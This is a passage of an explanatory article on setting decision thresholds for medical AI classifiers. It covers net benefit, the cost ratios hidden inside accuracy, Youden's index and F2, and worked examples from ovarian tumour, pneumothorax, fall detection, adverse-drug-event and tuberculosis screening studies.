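N is the number of patients, and the last factor is 1 divided by the cost ratio, or 1/9 at a 10% threshold. Among the 1,000 women above, ADNEX finds 398 cancers at that threshold and flags 177 benign tumours, so its net benefit is 0.398 − 0.177/9 = 0.378. Flagging everyone finds all 410 cancers but causes 590 false alarms, which gives 0.410 − 0.590/9 = 0.344. Flagging nobody gives 0. Using the model instead of flagging everyone is therefore equivalent to finding 34 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false alarms.

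Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results. For the same women:

| Threshold | Net benefit of ADNEX | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.387 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| 20% | 0.352 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 0.253 | −0.180 |

A surgeon who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary operation gains little from the model, because flagging everyone is nearly as good. The more a surgeon minds unnecessary operations, the more the model helps. Researchers can also compare a model with strategies other than flagging everyone. For example, *Development and Validation of a Nonremission Risk Prediction Model in First-Episode Psychosis* compares a model with a simpler rule based only on how long the patient's psychosis had gone untreated.

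A decision curve shows which strategy is best at a given cost ratio, so someone has to choose the ratio first. The curve can't show which threshold is best, because each threshold applies a different cost ratio. In the table, ADNEX's net benefit is highest at 6% only because false positives count for less there than at 50%.

### Cost ratios hidden in other rules

Many developers instead choose the threshold that maximises a statistic. Each of these rules assumes a cost ratio of misses to false alarms, even though it seems to avoid any judgment about costs.

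Maximizing accuracy counts every error equally, which sets the cost ratio at 1. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold should then be 50%, but in the ADNEX data it was 31%. This is probably because the model underestimated the risk for women it placed between 31% and 50%, roughly 60% of whom had cancer. Wynants and colleagues add that a threshold found this way varies from sample to sample, particularly in small datasets.

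**Youden's index** implies a cost ratio of (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, as the previous section showed. In a calibrated model this puts the threshold at the prevalence itself, 41% for these women. Smits illustrates the problem with tying the ratio to prevalence using two invented groups of 120 people. The test has the same recall and specificity in both, but the prevalence is 25% in one and 75% in the other. Youden's index gives the same cut-off for both groups, so one miss counts as much as three false alarms in the first, and one false alarm counts as much as three misses in the second. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who considers a missed lung cancer worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease.

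Smits objects to using the index by default, without checking whether anybody would choose its cost ratio, but does not reject it altogether. When a disease is rare and a positive result only means a visit to the doctor, a health system may want a rule that favours recall.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that fixed recall targets, such as "find at least 95% of cases", have no basis in decision theory either. The pneumothorax detector reaches 95% recall at a threshold of 0.300. If 3% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, that threshold does the least total harm of the five when a miss is as bad as 26 to 59 false alarms. The range is about 7 to 17 if 10% do, and about 78 to 182 if 1% do. A hospital group that imposed the same target on sites with such different rates would be valuing a missed pneumothorax very differently at each one.

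### Whose costs count

The ADNEX example includes only death and severe illness among the women who have the tumours. A health economist would probably also include financial costs and time off work. If the waiting list for specialist surgery is long, a false positive also delays an operation for someone who needs it, and Wynants and colleagues accept that as a reason to give false positives more weight. Each addition can move the threshold, so a hospital should decide whose harms to count before estimating them.

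Researchers often ask doctors what threshold to use. *Development and initial evaluation of a clinical prediction model* describes a tool for predicting which people with a first episode of psychosis will not respond to standard drugs. The researchers asked 15 clinicians at what level of risk they would prescribe clozapine, an antipsychotic usually kept for such patients, instead of a routine drug. This is a sensible way to learn what psychiatrists would accept, but patients would be the ones taking the clozapine. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgments tend to differ from patients' views and that patients' views ultimately matter more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends consulting patient focus groups as well as clinical experts before calculating the net benefit.

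Patients also differ from one another. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease:

threshold = (weight on treatment harm × risk of treatment harm) / (relative risk reduction × risk from untreated disease)

In an invented example, a disease severely harms 20% of the people who have it if untreated, treatment halves that risk, and treatment itself severely harms 2% of everyone who receives it. A patient who considers both harms equally bad should accept treatment when the probability of disease is above 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 20%. For a patient who considers the treatment harm twice as bad as the disease harm, the threshold is 40%.

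Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, conclude that built-in thresholds in diagnostic AI are ethically problematic for this reason. According to Stanford HAI's summary of their argument, *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), they want the software to show the doctor the probability of disease, so that doctor and patient can decide together whether to follow it up. A short questionnaire before the examination would ask, for instance, whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University preferred versions of this approach and rejected both a fixed threshold and software that personalises the threshold without involving the doctor.

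The principle seems right for decisions like ovarian surgery, where there is time for a conversation and the patient bears most of the consequences. But the summary's example thresholds show how badly intuition can go wrong. It gives 80% as a built-in threshold for following up a possible cancer, and 90% as one that might suit a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the cost formula, a patient with a 90% threshold considers one unnecessary follow-up as bad as nine missed cancers. Very few people can hold that view, and a questionnaire would be less likely to assign it to them if it asked directly how they weigh missed cancers against unnecessary follow-ups.

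Personal thresholds also fit poorly with a radiology worklist. Nobody asks patients about their attitude to risk before sorting a queue of X-rays, and a patient who gets a lower threshold moves ahead of others who had no say.

### Thresholds inferred from past practice

Another way to avoid asking people for numbers is to look at what doctors already do. Physicians are poor at estimating probabilities, so Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, derived thresholds from physicians' treatment recommendations instead.

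Patel, Steinberg and colleagues did this with real prescriptions in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior* (2021). They took 4,705 patients who had a cholesterol check at Stanford between 2009 and 2013 and had no history of cardiovascular disease or diabetes. For each patient, they calculated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a standard formula published in 2013 and looked up whether a doctor prescribed a statin within 180 days. Doctors prescribed one for 22.2% of the patients. The researchers then fitted a curve showing how the chance of a prescription rose with risk.

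They read two thresholds off the curve. At a risk of 23.0%, half of the patients got a statin, which they interpret as the point where doctors are indifferent between treating and not treating. At a risk of 3.6%, the chance of a prescription equalled the overall prescription rate of 22.2%. Among 23,291 patients seen after 2013, the thresholds were close to these values, at 23.7% and 3.9%. Guidelines published later used cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20%.

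23.0% corresponds to a cost ratio of about 3.3 under the cost formula, and 3.6% to about 27. Patel and colleagues state that only the 50% point has an interpretation in decision theory, but even that interpretation is weak, because doctors did not have these risk scores before 2013 and the guidelines of the time told them to prescribe according to cholesterol targets. If doctors respond to something other than the score, the curve rises slowly and the 50% point falls far to the right, whatever they think about the harms of statins. The median risk among treated patients was only 6.1%, so few patients had a risk near 23%.

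Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that past practice can be out of date or biased against some groups, and that a threshold based on it may make the bias permanent. The method is better suited to checking a proposed threshold than to setting one. If a new alert would fire at a much lower risk than most doctors now act on, the hospital should find out why before switching it on.

*Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, a 2026 study set in the emergency department, tested three thresholds. One was inferred from earlier research, which found that half of primary care clinicians would treat at a 42.3% probability of infection. This implies that they consider a miss only 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers based their main threshold on a policy goal, lowering it one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections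 than physicians did in every demographic group. This method uses physicians' record as a minimum standard but does not account for their attitude to overtreatment. The third threshold was chosen to maximise Youden's index.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

One objection to setting the threshold from these costs is that nobody can say how many false alarms are as bad as a missed cancer. Gouvernet and colleagues report that people find it difficult to put values on health outcomes and that clinicians are reluctant to let costs influence treatment. Expert bodies also disagree. For example, Wynants and colleagues describe how American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease in 2013 and a national task force later raised it.

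Every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone has stated it. Assuming 3% prevalence, a hospital that leaves the pneumothorax detector at 0.400 is acting as if one miss were less bad than 15 false alarms. It is worth working out the implied ratio and asking whether anyone would defend it, but this doesn't establish what the ratio should be.

A rough idea of how the two errors compare is often enough. Smits points out that knowing which one is more important to avoid can be sufficient. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for the smallest and largest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive, then evaluating the model across that range. For ovarian cancer, they suggest a lower bound of 1% on the threshold, for a very risk-averse person. For severe illness in general, they expect the upper bound to be no more than 50%. ADNEX has a higher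 net benefit than flagging everyone or nobody at all four thresholds from 6% to 50% in the table above, so people who disagree within those limits about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still agree to use the model.

They may even agree on a setting, because everyone who puts the cost of a missed pneumothorax between 26 and 59 false alarms should choose 0.300 from the manufacturer's list. If the true ratio is 100, the total cost at 0.300 is 8% higher than at the best setting, and if the true ratio is 10, it is 21% higher. More extreme settings can do worse. The total cost would be 61% higher than necessary if a hospital chose 0.400 and the true ratio was 100, and about twice as high as necessary if it chose 0.200 and the true ratio was 10. When the cost ratio is very uncertain, a setting in the middle is the safer choice.

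Hospitals can weigh misses against false alarms without discussing costs explicitly. In the programme described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the developers show the clinical team the number of alerts, the precision and the recall at several thresholds, and the team chooses one that it can manage. Also showing the number of extra false alarms for each extra case detected as the threshold is lowered would help the team see the trade-off it was accepting.

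### Falls, and other events in continuous monitoring

A wearable fall detector runs all day and has no fixed number of patients or images to classify, so its users experience false alarms as a rate per hour. *Review of Fall Detection Techniques* (2016) found that most studies of these devices left out the costs of errors, even though a missed fall and a false alarm should clearly not count equally.

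Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, put the costs in. They used recordings of 145 real falls by 41 people who wore a motion sensor on the lower back. Each recording lasts 20 minutes and contains one fall. The program scores overlapping stretches of the signal, and alarms less than a minute apart count as one. For cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10, the researchers tried 100 thresholds and kept the one with the lowest total cost. These are the results for their best classifier:

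| Cost ratio | Threshold | Falls detected | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 0.50 | 74.8% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 78.4% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 87.5% | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 89.1% | 1.68 |

The formula would have given 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.09 for the four cost ratios, so these scores are not calibrated probabilities of a fall either. The researchers then tried the threshold for a cost ratio of 2 on nine people whose recordings they had set aside. The classifier detected 19 of their 21 falls with four false alarms, compared with 16 falls and two false alarms at the default threshold. With so few falls, the size of the gain is uncertain, but the threshold worked on new people.

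It would be a mistake to program a real device with the 0.19 threshold only because a missed fall seems about ten times as bad as a false alarm, since the right threshold also depends on how often the wearer falls. These recordings contain three falls per hour. At that rate, lowering the threshold from the default to 0.19 adds about three false alarms for each extra fall detected, which is worthwhile if a missed fall is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who fell once a month and wore the sensor day and night would get about 6,700 more false alarms for each extra fall detected, if the hourly rate of false alarms at each threshold stayed the same. Even at the default, this person would get about 340 false alarms for every fall detected, and so would be better off without the device if a missed fall is only ten times as bad as a false alarm.

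Aderinola and colleagues caution that their false alarm rates may not hold in everyday life, and a sleeping person would presumably set off fewer. A cost ratio of 10 may also be far too low. If the wearer can cancel a false alarm by pressing a button, 340 of them might be acceptable to avoid a night lying on the floor, but not if each one sends out an ambulance.

Some designers set the threshold very high to limit false alarms. *TaFall* (2026) describes a thermal sensor for the home that reports a fall only when the classifier puts its probability above 95%. Its designers warn that a false alarm rate of just 2% can mean dozens of false alerts a day, and they measured a rate of 0.00126% with their settings. Taken literally, a 95% threshold implies that one false alarm is as bad as 19 missed falls, which they surely don't believe. More likely, falls are much rarer at home than in the training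 data, so a score of 95% corresponds to a far lower probability that someone has fallen.

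## Why is F2 used when missed events matter most, and what does it assume?

F2 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, giving recall more weight. Developers who consider a miss worse than a false alarm often choose the threshold with the highest F2, so they don't have to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of software that finds polyps in colonoscopy video, gives the usual reason for this choice, which is that a missed lesion carries more clinical risk than a false alarm. But F2 implicitly assumes such a number, as accuracy and Youden's index do, and for F2 the number changes with the classifier and the patients. When a disease is rare, the threshold with the highest F2 can be far too high for a hospital that worries mainly about misses.

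### The formula

F2 belongs to a family of scores called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives recall more weight. Setting β to 1 gives F1, which treats precision and recall alike, and setting it to 2 gives F2. In terms of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP):

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

In the invented group of 100 patients at the start, the classifier produced 9 true positives, 1 false negative and 9 false positives. Its F2 is 45 / (45 + 4 + 9), or 0.78, and its F1 is 0.64. F2 is higher because the classifier's recall (90%) is higher than its precision (50%).

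F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. If 3% of patients have a disease and a program flags everybody, recall is 100% and precision is 3%. The ordinary average of the two is about 52%, even though the program is useless, while F1 is about 6% and F2 about 13%.

The score comes from research on document search. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Information Retrieval*, wanted a single measure of how well a search served a user who cares about both finding relevant documents and avoiding irrelevant ones. According to Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, the score got the letter F by accident, when the organisers of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text took it from a different function in the book. They also found that many later papers give no reason for using the score, or only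 that others in the field use it.

### What "twice as important" means

Van Rijsbergen describes β as suiting a user "who attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". That makes F2 sound as if a percentage point of recall were always worth two points of precision, but the definition behind the phrase is different. β is the ratio between recall and precision at which the user would swap a small amount of one for an equal amount of the other. (The book prints this ratio upside down, as precision over recall, but its own formula only works the other way round.)

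A percentage point of recall and a percentage point of precision add equally to F2 when recall is twice precision. At 80% recall and 40% precision, one more point of either raises F2 from 0.667 to 0.672. When recall and precision are equal, a point of recall is worth four points of precision, because the formula squares β, which is 2 for F2. At 40% recall and 80% precision, it is worth sixteen. F2 therefore rewards gains in recall most when recall is low relative to precision, and less once recall is well above precision.

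Christen and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between F1 and F2. Two classifiers sort the same 1,000 cases, 300 of which are positive, and their precision and recall are almost exactly swapped. The counts follow from the published percentages, and the F2 values follow from the counts:

| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
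| Classifier A | 195 | 105 | 12 | 94.2% | 65.0% | 0.769 | 0.693 |
| Classifier B | 280 | 20 | 148 | 65.4% | 93.3% | 0.769 | 0.860 |

F1 does not distinguish between the two, although one misses five times as many cases as the other. F2 clearly favours B, which misses fewer cases. This is the main argument for F2 in medicine, and it is a good but limited one.

Classifier B finds 85 more cases than A and raises 136 more false alarms, which is 1.6 for each extra case. Since the two have the same F1, a miss weighs 1.6 times as much as a false alarm in this comparison, even though people often call F1 the balanced version.

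### The threshold with the highest F2

The 1.6 comes from the way F-beta responds to each additional alert. True positives and false negatives add up to the number of cases, and true positives and false positives add up to the number of alerts, so F2 can also be written as:

F2 = 5TP / (4 × cases + alerts)

The number of cases is the same at every threshold. Suppose the classifier flags one more patient, who has the disease with probability p. On average, the top of the fraction grows by 5p and the bottom grows by 1. F2 then rises if 5p is greater than the current F2, just as a student's average rises if the next mark is above it. The classifier should therefore keep flagging patients, from the highest probability down, until p reaches:

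threshold = F / 5

Here, F is the highest F2 the classifier can attain on these patients, and the scores have to be calibrated. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved similarly that the best threshold for F1 is half the highest attainable F1. They note that their results extend to other values of β.

The cost formula from the previous section converts this threshold into a cost ratio, which is (5 − F) / F for F2 and (2 − F) / F for F1:

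| Best attainable score | F2 threshold | F2 cost ratio | F1 threshold | F1 cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 5.25 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 24 | 10% | 9 |

The 4 in front of FN in the formula for F2 is therefore the lowest weight that F2 can give a miss relative to a false alarm, and it applies only to a perfect classifier. For any classifier that makes errors, the relative weight is higher, and it rises as performance falls. But a missed pneumothorax does the same harm however well the network performs overall.

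The same formula can show when F1 is a doubtful choice. Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, built a program that looks for weak hearts in electrocardiograms, to find patients before they develop symptoms of heart failure. They set the threshold by maximising F1, which was 0.645 on their internal test set. If the program's scores are calibrated and F1 was similar in the tuning data, the threshold is about 32% and the cost ratio about 2. That would mean a missed weak heart is only about twice as bad as an unnecessary heart ultrasound, which is a strange assumption for a screening programme. Zhou and colleagues followed earlier work to keep their results comparable, but a hospital adopting the program would have good reason to choose a new threshold.

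Lipton and colleagues also point out that whether a patient gets an alert depends on who else is in the group, which they call the batch observation. Suppose a patient has a 10% probability of disease. If everyone else in a large group has a probability of 50%, the best F2 is 0.83 and the threshold is 17%, so the patient gets no alert. If everyone else has a probability of 5%, the best F2 is 0.21 and the threshold is 4%, so the same patient gets an alert.

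As the second group also shows, a classifier that gives everybody the same score has its highest F1 and F2 when it flags everybody. Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a program to assign 26,853 subject labels to biomedical articles and chose the thresholds that maximised the average F1 across labels. The program could not recognise some of the rare labels, so the best thresholds for those labels were close to zero. It attached labels such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the articles, yet the average F1 still looked fine. If developers tuned a chest X-ray product on its average F-score across dozens of findings, it could likewise flag large numbers of patients for a rare finding that it cannot detect.

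Chance can also push the threshold too high. If the highest-scoring patient in a small sample happens to have the disease, a threshold that flags only that patient can have a higher F1 in that sample than lower thresholds that would do better on new patients. A formula by Lipton and colleagues implies that this can happen in samples of up to about 9,900 patients when the classifier is useless and 1% of patients have the disease.

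### When the highest F2 is at a high threshold

People often choose F2 expecting it to give a low threshold. The pneumothorax detector shows that it may not. The next table gives F2 at the manufacturer's five settings, first for a hospital where 3% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and then for a test set with the same share of positives as the manufacturer's original one:

| Threshold | Recall | F2 at 3% prevalence | F2 in the test set (44% positive) |
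|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 97.1% | 0.553 | 0.947 |
| 0.250 | 96.2% | 0.634 | **0.949** |
| 0.300 | 95.0% | 0.693 | 0.945 |
| 0.350 | 93.1% | 0.733 | 0.933 |
| 0.400 | 90.7% | **0.759** | 0.916 |

In the test set, F2 is highest at a threshold of 0.250, though 0.200 and 0.300 are nearly as good. In the hospital, F2 rises up to 0.400, the listed threshold with the lowest recall, and might rise further above it. F1 is also highest at 0.400, so at this prevalence F2's extra weight on recall doesn't change the choice of threshold.

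With a best F2 of 0.76, a miss counts as much as 5.6 false alarms. In this hospital, lowering the threshold from 0.400 to 0.350 would add 15 false alarms for each extra pneumothorax found, so F2 would fall. In the test set, where nearly half the X-rays are positive, the same change adds less than one false alarm per extra case found.

A hospital that considers a missed pneumothorax as bad as 50 false alarms should use a threshold of 0.300, as the previous section showed. Maximising F2 would instead give a threshold of 0.400 and a total cost about 30% higher at that 50:1 ratio. The hospital could get to 0.300 by using a β of 5, which gives a cost ratio of 28 on these figures. But it could only know that 5 is a suitable β if it already had a cost ratio in mind, in which case it wouldn't need F-beta.

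The table also shows why comparing F2 across studies can mislead. At the 0.400 setting, the detector's F2 is 0.92 in the test set and 0.76 in the hospital, although its recall and specificity are the same in both. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that F-beta scores are not comparable between datasets with different prevalence. A hospital can therefore learn very little about the F2 it would get from a developer's advertised F2 of 0.95 if disease was much more common in the test set.

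### Adverse drug events in Dutch hospital records

Murphy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds by F1 and by F2 and reported the results of both in *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents*. Doctors record adverse drug events (harm caused by a medicine) mostly in free text, so a hospital that wants to count them would have to pay someone to read it all.

The researchers trained several language models on 102 progress notes from an Amsterdam intensive care unit. The models had to find pairs of a drug and a disorder in which the doctor suspected that the drug had caused the disorder. The researchers looked for the thresholds with the best F1 and the best F2 on a part of these notes, then applied them to 100 discharge letters from two other hospitals. An expert panel had confirmed an adverse drug event in 36 of the letters. These are the results for the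 best model, MedRoBERTa.nl, averaged over five training runs:

| Threshold chosen by | Published precision | Published recall | Specificity | Precision for letters with an event | Recall for letters with an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 79.4% | 67.4% | 95.9% | about 84% | about 39% |
| F2 | 73.6% | 73.6% | 80.6% | about 66% | about 67% |

The last two columns are recalculated. Murphy and colleagues state that the model detected between 67% and 74% of the letters with an event, but they seem to have misread their own table. The published precision and recall fit the published specificity only if each is an average over two groups, the letters with an event and those without. The published "recall" is then the average of the specificity and the true recall, which is the share of letters with an event that the model detected. Doubling the published figure and subtracting the specificity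 gives the true recall, the one a pharmacist would care about.

On the recalculated figures, the F1 threshold found about 14 of the 36 letters with an event and raised 3 false alarms. The F2 threshold found about 24 and raised 12. That is roughly one more false alarm for each extra letter found, a lower ratio than in the earlier examples. The improvement is also much bigger than it appears from the published recall.

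The recalculation also explains a result that Murphy and colleagues found interesting in a second test, on intensive care notes: recall was slightly lower with the F2 threshold (62.0%) than with the F1 threshold (62.7%). If these figures are averages as well, the real recall rose from about 43% to 79%, while specificity fell from 83% to 45%. The F2 threshold would then have caught many more events, as the researchers wanted, but also raised considerably more false alarms.

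The researchers recommend F2 for choosing thresholds when it is important not to miss adverse drug events. Their results are a good argument for a lower threshold than F1 gave, but they don't show that the F2 threshold was the right one. On the 100 letters, it had an F2 of about 0.67, while flagging every letter would have given 0.74. The program was meant to save hospitals from reading every letter, but by the researchers' own measure they would have done better to read them all without it.

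One likely reason is that the researchers tuned the threshold on individual drug-disorder pairs but used it to sort whole letters. Fewer than 1% of pairs in the training data were adverse events, while more than a third of the letters contained one. The exact figures are also uncertain because only 36 letters were positive.

### Setting a minimum recall instead

Even with the F2 threshold, the Dutch model missed a third of the letters with an event. The F2 formula allows this because good precision can make up for poor recall. A developer who wants a minimum recall, such as 90%, can instead choose the highest threshold that reaches it. Lower thresholds would also meet the minimum, but they would add false alarms.

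In *Beyond Blur*, Engel (2026) used this rule for a program that checks whether patients' skin photographs are good enough for a dermatologist to assess remotely. A positive here is a usable set of photographs, not a disease. Engel rejected both F1 and Youden's index because turning away usable photographs may leave the patient without care, whereas letting poor ones through mostly wastes a doctor's time.

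Engel set the threshold on 331 cases that three dermatologists had disagreed about. The highest threshold with at least 90% recall was 0.488. It passed 208 of the 231 usable cases and 50 of the 100 unusable ones, so specificity was 50%. Engel then applied the same threshold to 357 cases that all three dermatologists had agreed on. For these cases, recall was 94.2%, specificity 84.4% and precision 97.7%.

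The rule's main advantage over maximising F2 is that a clinician can understand and check it, because it states how many patients with the condition may be missed, such as no more than one in ten. The threshold it selects also depends less on prevalence. For the pneumothorax detector, a minimum sensitivity of 90% selects 0.400 from the manufacturer's list both in the test set and in the hospital, while the threshold with the highest F2 is 0.250 in the test set and 0.400 in the hospital.

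But the minimum is only a target. Engel says the threshold guarantees that the program correctly identifies at least 90% of usable cases, yet the 95% confidence interval for recall in the first group runs from 85.5% to 93.3%. The eye-screening software in the Seoul study fell well short of its 99% target.

As the previous section showed, a recall target implies a cost ratio that shifts with prevalence. The ratio also depends on the quality of the classifier. Reaching 90% recall might mean two false alarms per case with a good classifier and two hundred with a poor one, yet both meet the target. A sensible user of a recall target therefore checks the specificity and precision at the resulting threshold, as Engel did, and is willing to conclude that the classifier is not good enough to use.

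### Ignored true negatives and hidden costs

The formula for F2 does not include true negatives. Suppose a program finds 90 of 100 cases and raises 100 false alarms. Its F2 is 0.76 whether it tested 200 healthy people and wrongly flagged half of them, or tested 100,000 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand. This is reasonable in document search, where the number of irrelevant pages left out doesn't matter. Christen and colleagues argue that it is rarely reasonable in medicine, because people without cancer have a strong interest in not being told they may have it. They conclude that the score is suitable only when the negative group is of no interest.

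*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) also criticises F1 because it ignores true negatives, has no simple interpretation and changes value if the two groups swap labels. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, F1 is 0.82 if malignant tumours count as positives and 0.76 if benign ones do. The paper extends its criticism to F-beta in general.

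The complaint that F2 ignores true negatives is fair for comparisons between different groups of patients, but weaker for comparisons of thresholds on the same patients, because the number of healthy people is then fixed and each extra false alarm means one fewer true negative. Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend, leaves true negatives out of its formula too. F2 also changes when the labels are swapped, but this is hardly a fault, because F2 is meant to treat people with and without the condition differently.

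The hidden cost ratio is a much better reason to be wary. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows where it comes from by rearranging the formula. For F2 the result is:

1 − F2 = (4 × misses + false alarms) / (4 × cases + alerts)

The numerator is a total cost that counts a miss as four false alarms. Alone, it would set the cost ratio at 4 for every classifier. But the denominator grows with every alert, right or wrong, so if two classifiers have the same total cost, the one that flags more people gets a better score.

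Ferrer illustrates this for F1 with three systems that each make 90 errors on the same 1,000 samples, 100 of which are positive. The first makes only false alarms and has an F1 of 0.69. The second makes 45 errors of each kind and has an F1 of 0.55. The third makes only misses and has an F1 of 0.18. F1 is supposed to weigh the two kinds of error equally, but here it penalizes misses more, which may suit someone who thinks misses are worse. Ferrer advises dropping the division, stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and adding up the errors with that weight.

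### When nobody can count the true negatives

The best defence of F2 applies to tasks where true negatives cannot be counted. Software that looks for polyps draws boxes on a video image. Researchers can count the polyps it finds, the polyps it misses and the boxes it draws in the wrong place, but they have no sensible way to count the places where it correctly drew nothing. *TRUE-Colon* describes true negatives as undefined at this level, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) adds that specificity cannot be computed in such cases. Without specificity, researchers cannot use the ROC curve or Youden's index, but they can still use precision, recall and F2. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats classifying a whole image and finding objects in it as separate problems, and advises researchers to decide which one they have before choosing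 a metric.

Lipton and colleagues mention that a single score is useful in competitions, where the organisers have to name a winner, though they consider separate figures for precision and recall more informative. F2 is a reasonable choice for ranking polyp detectors on the same videos.

F2 doesn't require true negatives, but this is a weaker reason to use it for choosing a threshold than it seems. A weighted sum of misses and false alarms doesn't require them either, and it keeps the relative weight the user gave to each. Studies can also describe the burden of false alarms in other ways. *TRUE-Colon*, for example, counts how often the software raises an alert on video frames that contain no polyp.

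The wearable fall detector from the previous section shows how much F2 and the threshold it favors can change when falls are rarer. The test recordings contained three falls per hour, and at that rate F2 is highest, at about 0.84, with a threshold of 0.28. The implied cost ratio is 5, and the researchers found the same threshold when they set the cost ratio to 5. For a person who wears the sensor day and night and falls once a month, with the same hourly rates of false alarms, F2 is at most 0.015 at the five thresholds they reported. It is highest at the default of 0.50, where the device misses a quarter of all falls.

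## Why can a threshold that works in one clinic fail in another?

A threshold can fail in a new clinic because the disease is rarer there, the patients are less ill or have other conditions, a different machine or software version has shifted the scores, or the threshold was set using too few cases. Each problem needs a different fix. All four occur in tuberculosis screening, where programmes set the threshold themselves.

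In a typical tuberculosis screening programme, a van with an X-ray machine visits a neighbourhood, and software scores each chest X-ray for signs of the disease. People whose X-rays score at or above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended that programmes may use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over (WHO, 2021). The recommendation covers screening and triage, which here means sorting patients who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The evidence came from three products, each set to the threshold that gave 90% recall, and WHO let users define their own thresholds.

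In June 2025, WHO approved six software products for detecting TB after an independent assessment by FIND, a diagnostics foundation. Anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment, according to the announcement, which the patient organisation EATG reproduced in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Approval does not determine which threshold a programme should use. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a WHO co-author, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) advise programmes to choose a recall target and then check on local patients which threshold reaches it.

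### Rarer disease

Suppose a product exactly meets WHO's minimum target for a tuberculosis triage test, which is 90% recall and 70% specificity. Among 1,000 clinic patients, 15% of whom have tuberculosis, it flags 390 people and finds 135 cases, so the laboratory runs about three tests for each case found. Among 1,000 people in a neighbourhood where 1% have the disease, it flags 306 and finds nine cases, so the laboratory runs 34 tests for each case found.

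At this threshold, the classifier still detects nine in ten cases, but the laboratory does almost as much work to find 9 cases as to find 135. The difference in prevalence is realistic, since WHO expects 10–20% in triage and under 5% in screening. A screening programme that uses the clinic's threshold may run out of tests or money, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

### Milder disease and scarred lungs

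Neighbourhood screening also finds people at an earlier stage of the disease. Their X-rays look closer to normal, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

The effect is large for CAD4TB, a Dutch product that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) pooled five community studies from South Africa, with 501 people who had tuberculosis and 938 who did not. Version 7 needed a threshold of 5 to find 90% of the cases. In clinic patients from seven countries who had all been coughing for at least two weeks, the same version found 90% of cases at a threshold of about 36.

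The clinic figure comes from an early analysis of five products. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), the published comparison, covers seven products and 3,901 patients. At 90% recall, specificity ranged from 30.9% for the worst product to 73.5% for CAD4TB. qXR and INSIGHT CXR also reached the 70% specificity target.

One threshold did not suit all seven countries. In the early analysis, CAD4TB's recall at the common threshold was 80% in Tanzania and as high as 95.5% elsewhere. Three quarters of the Tanzanian cases had relatively few bacteria in their sputum. Lowering the threshold in Tanzania raised recall to 90% but reduced specificity to 47.6%. In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, the researchers could raise the threshold and still keep 90% recall, with a specificity of 77% to 81%. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because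 every country's confidence interval for recall either included the overall 90% or lay above it.

Clinics also differ in how many of their patients have had tuberculosis before or have HIV. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that the software can mistake for active disease, so a district with many former patients gets more false alarms. HIV lowers recall, because tuberculosis is often harder to see on the X-rays of people who have both. Two clinics with the same prevalence can therefore need different thresholds, much as inpatients and outpatients in Munich did.

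### New equipment and software updates

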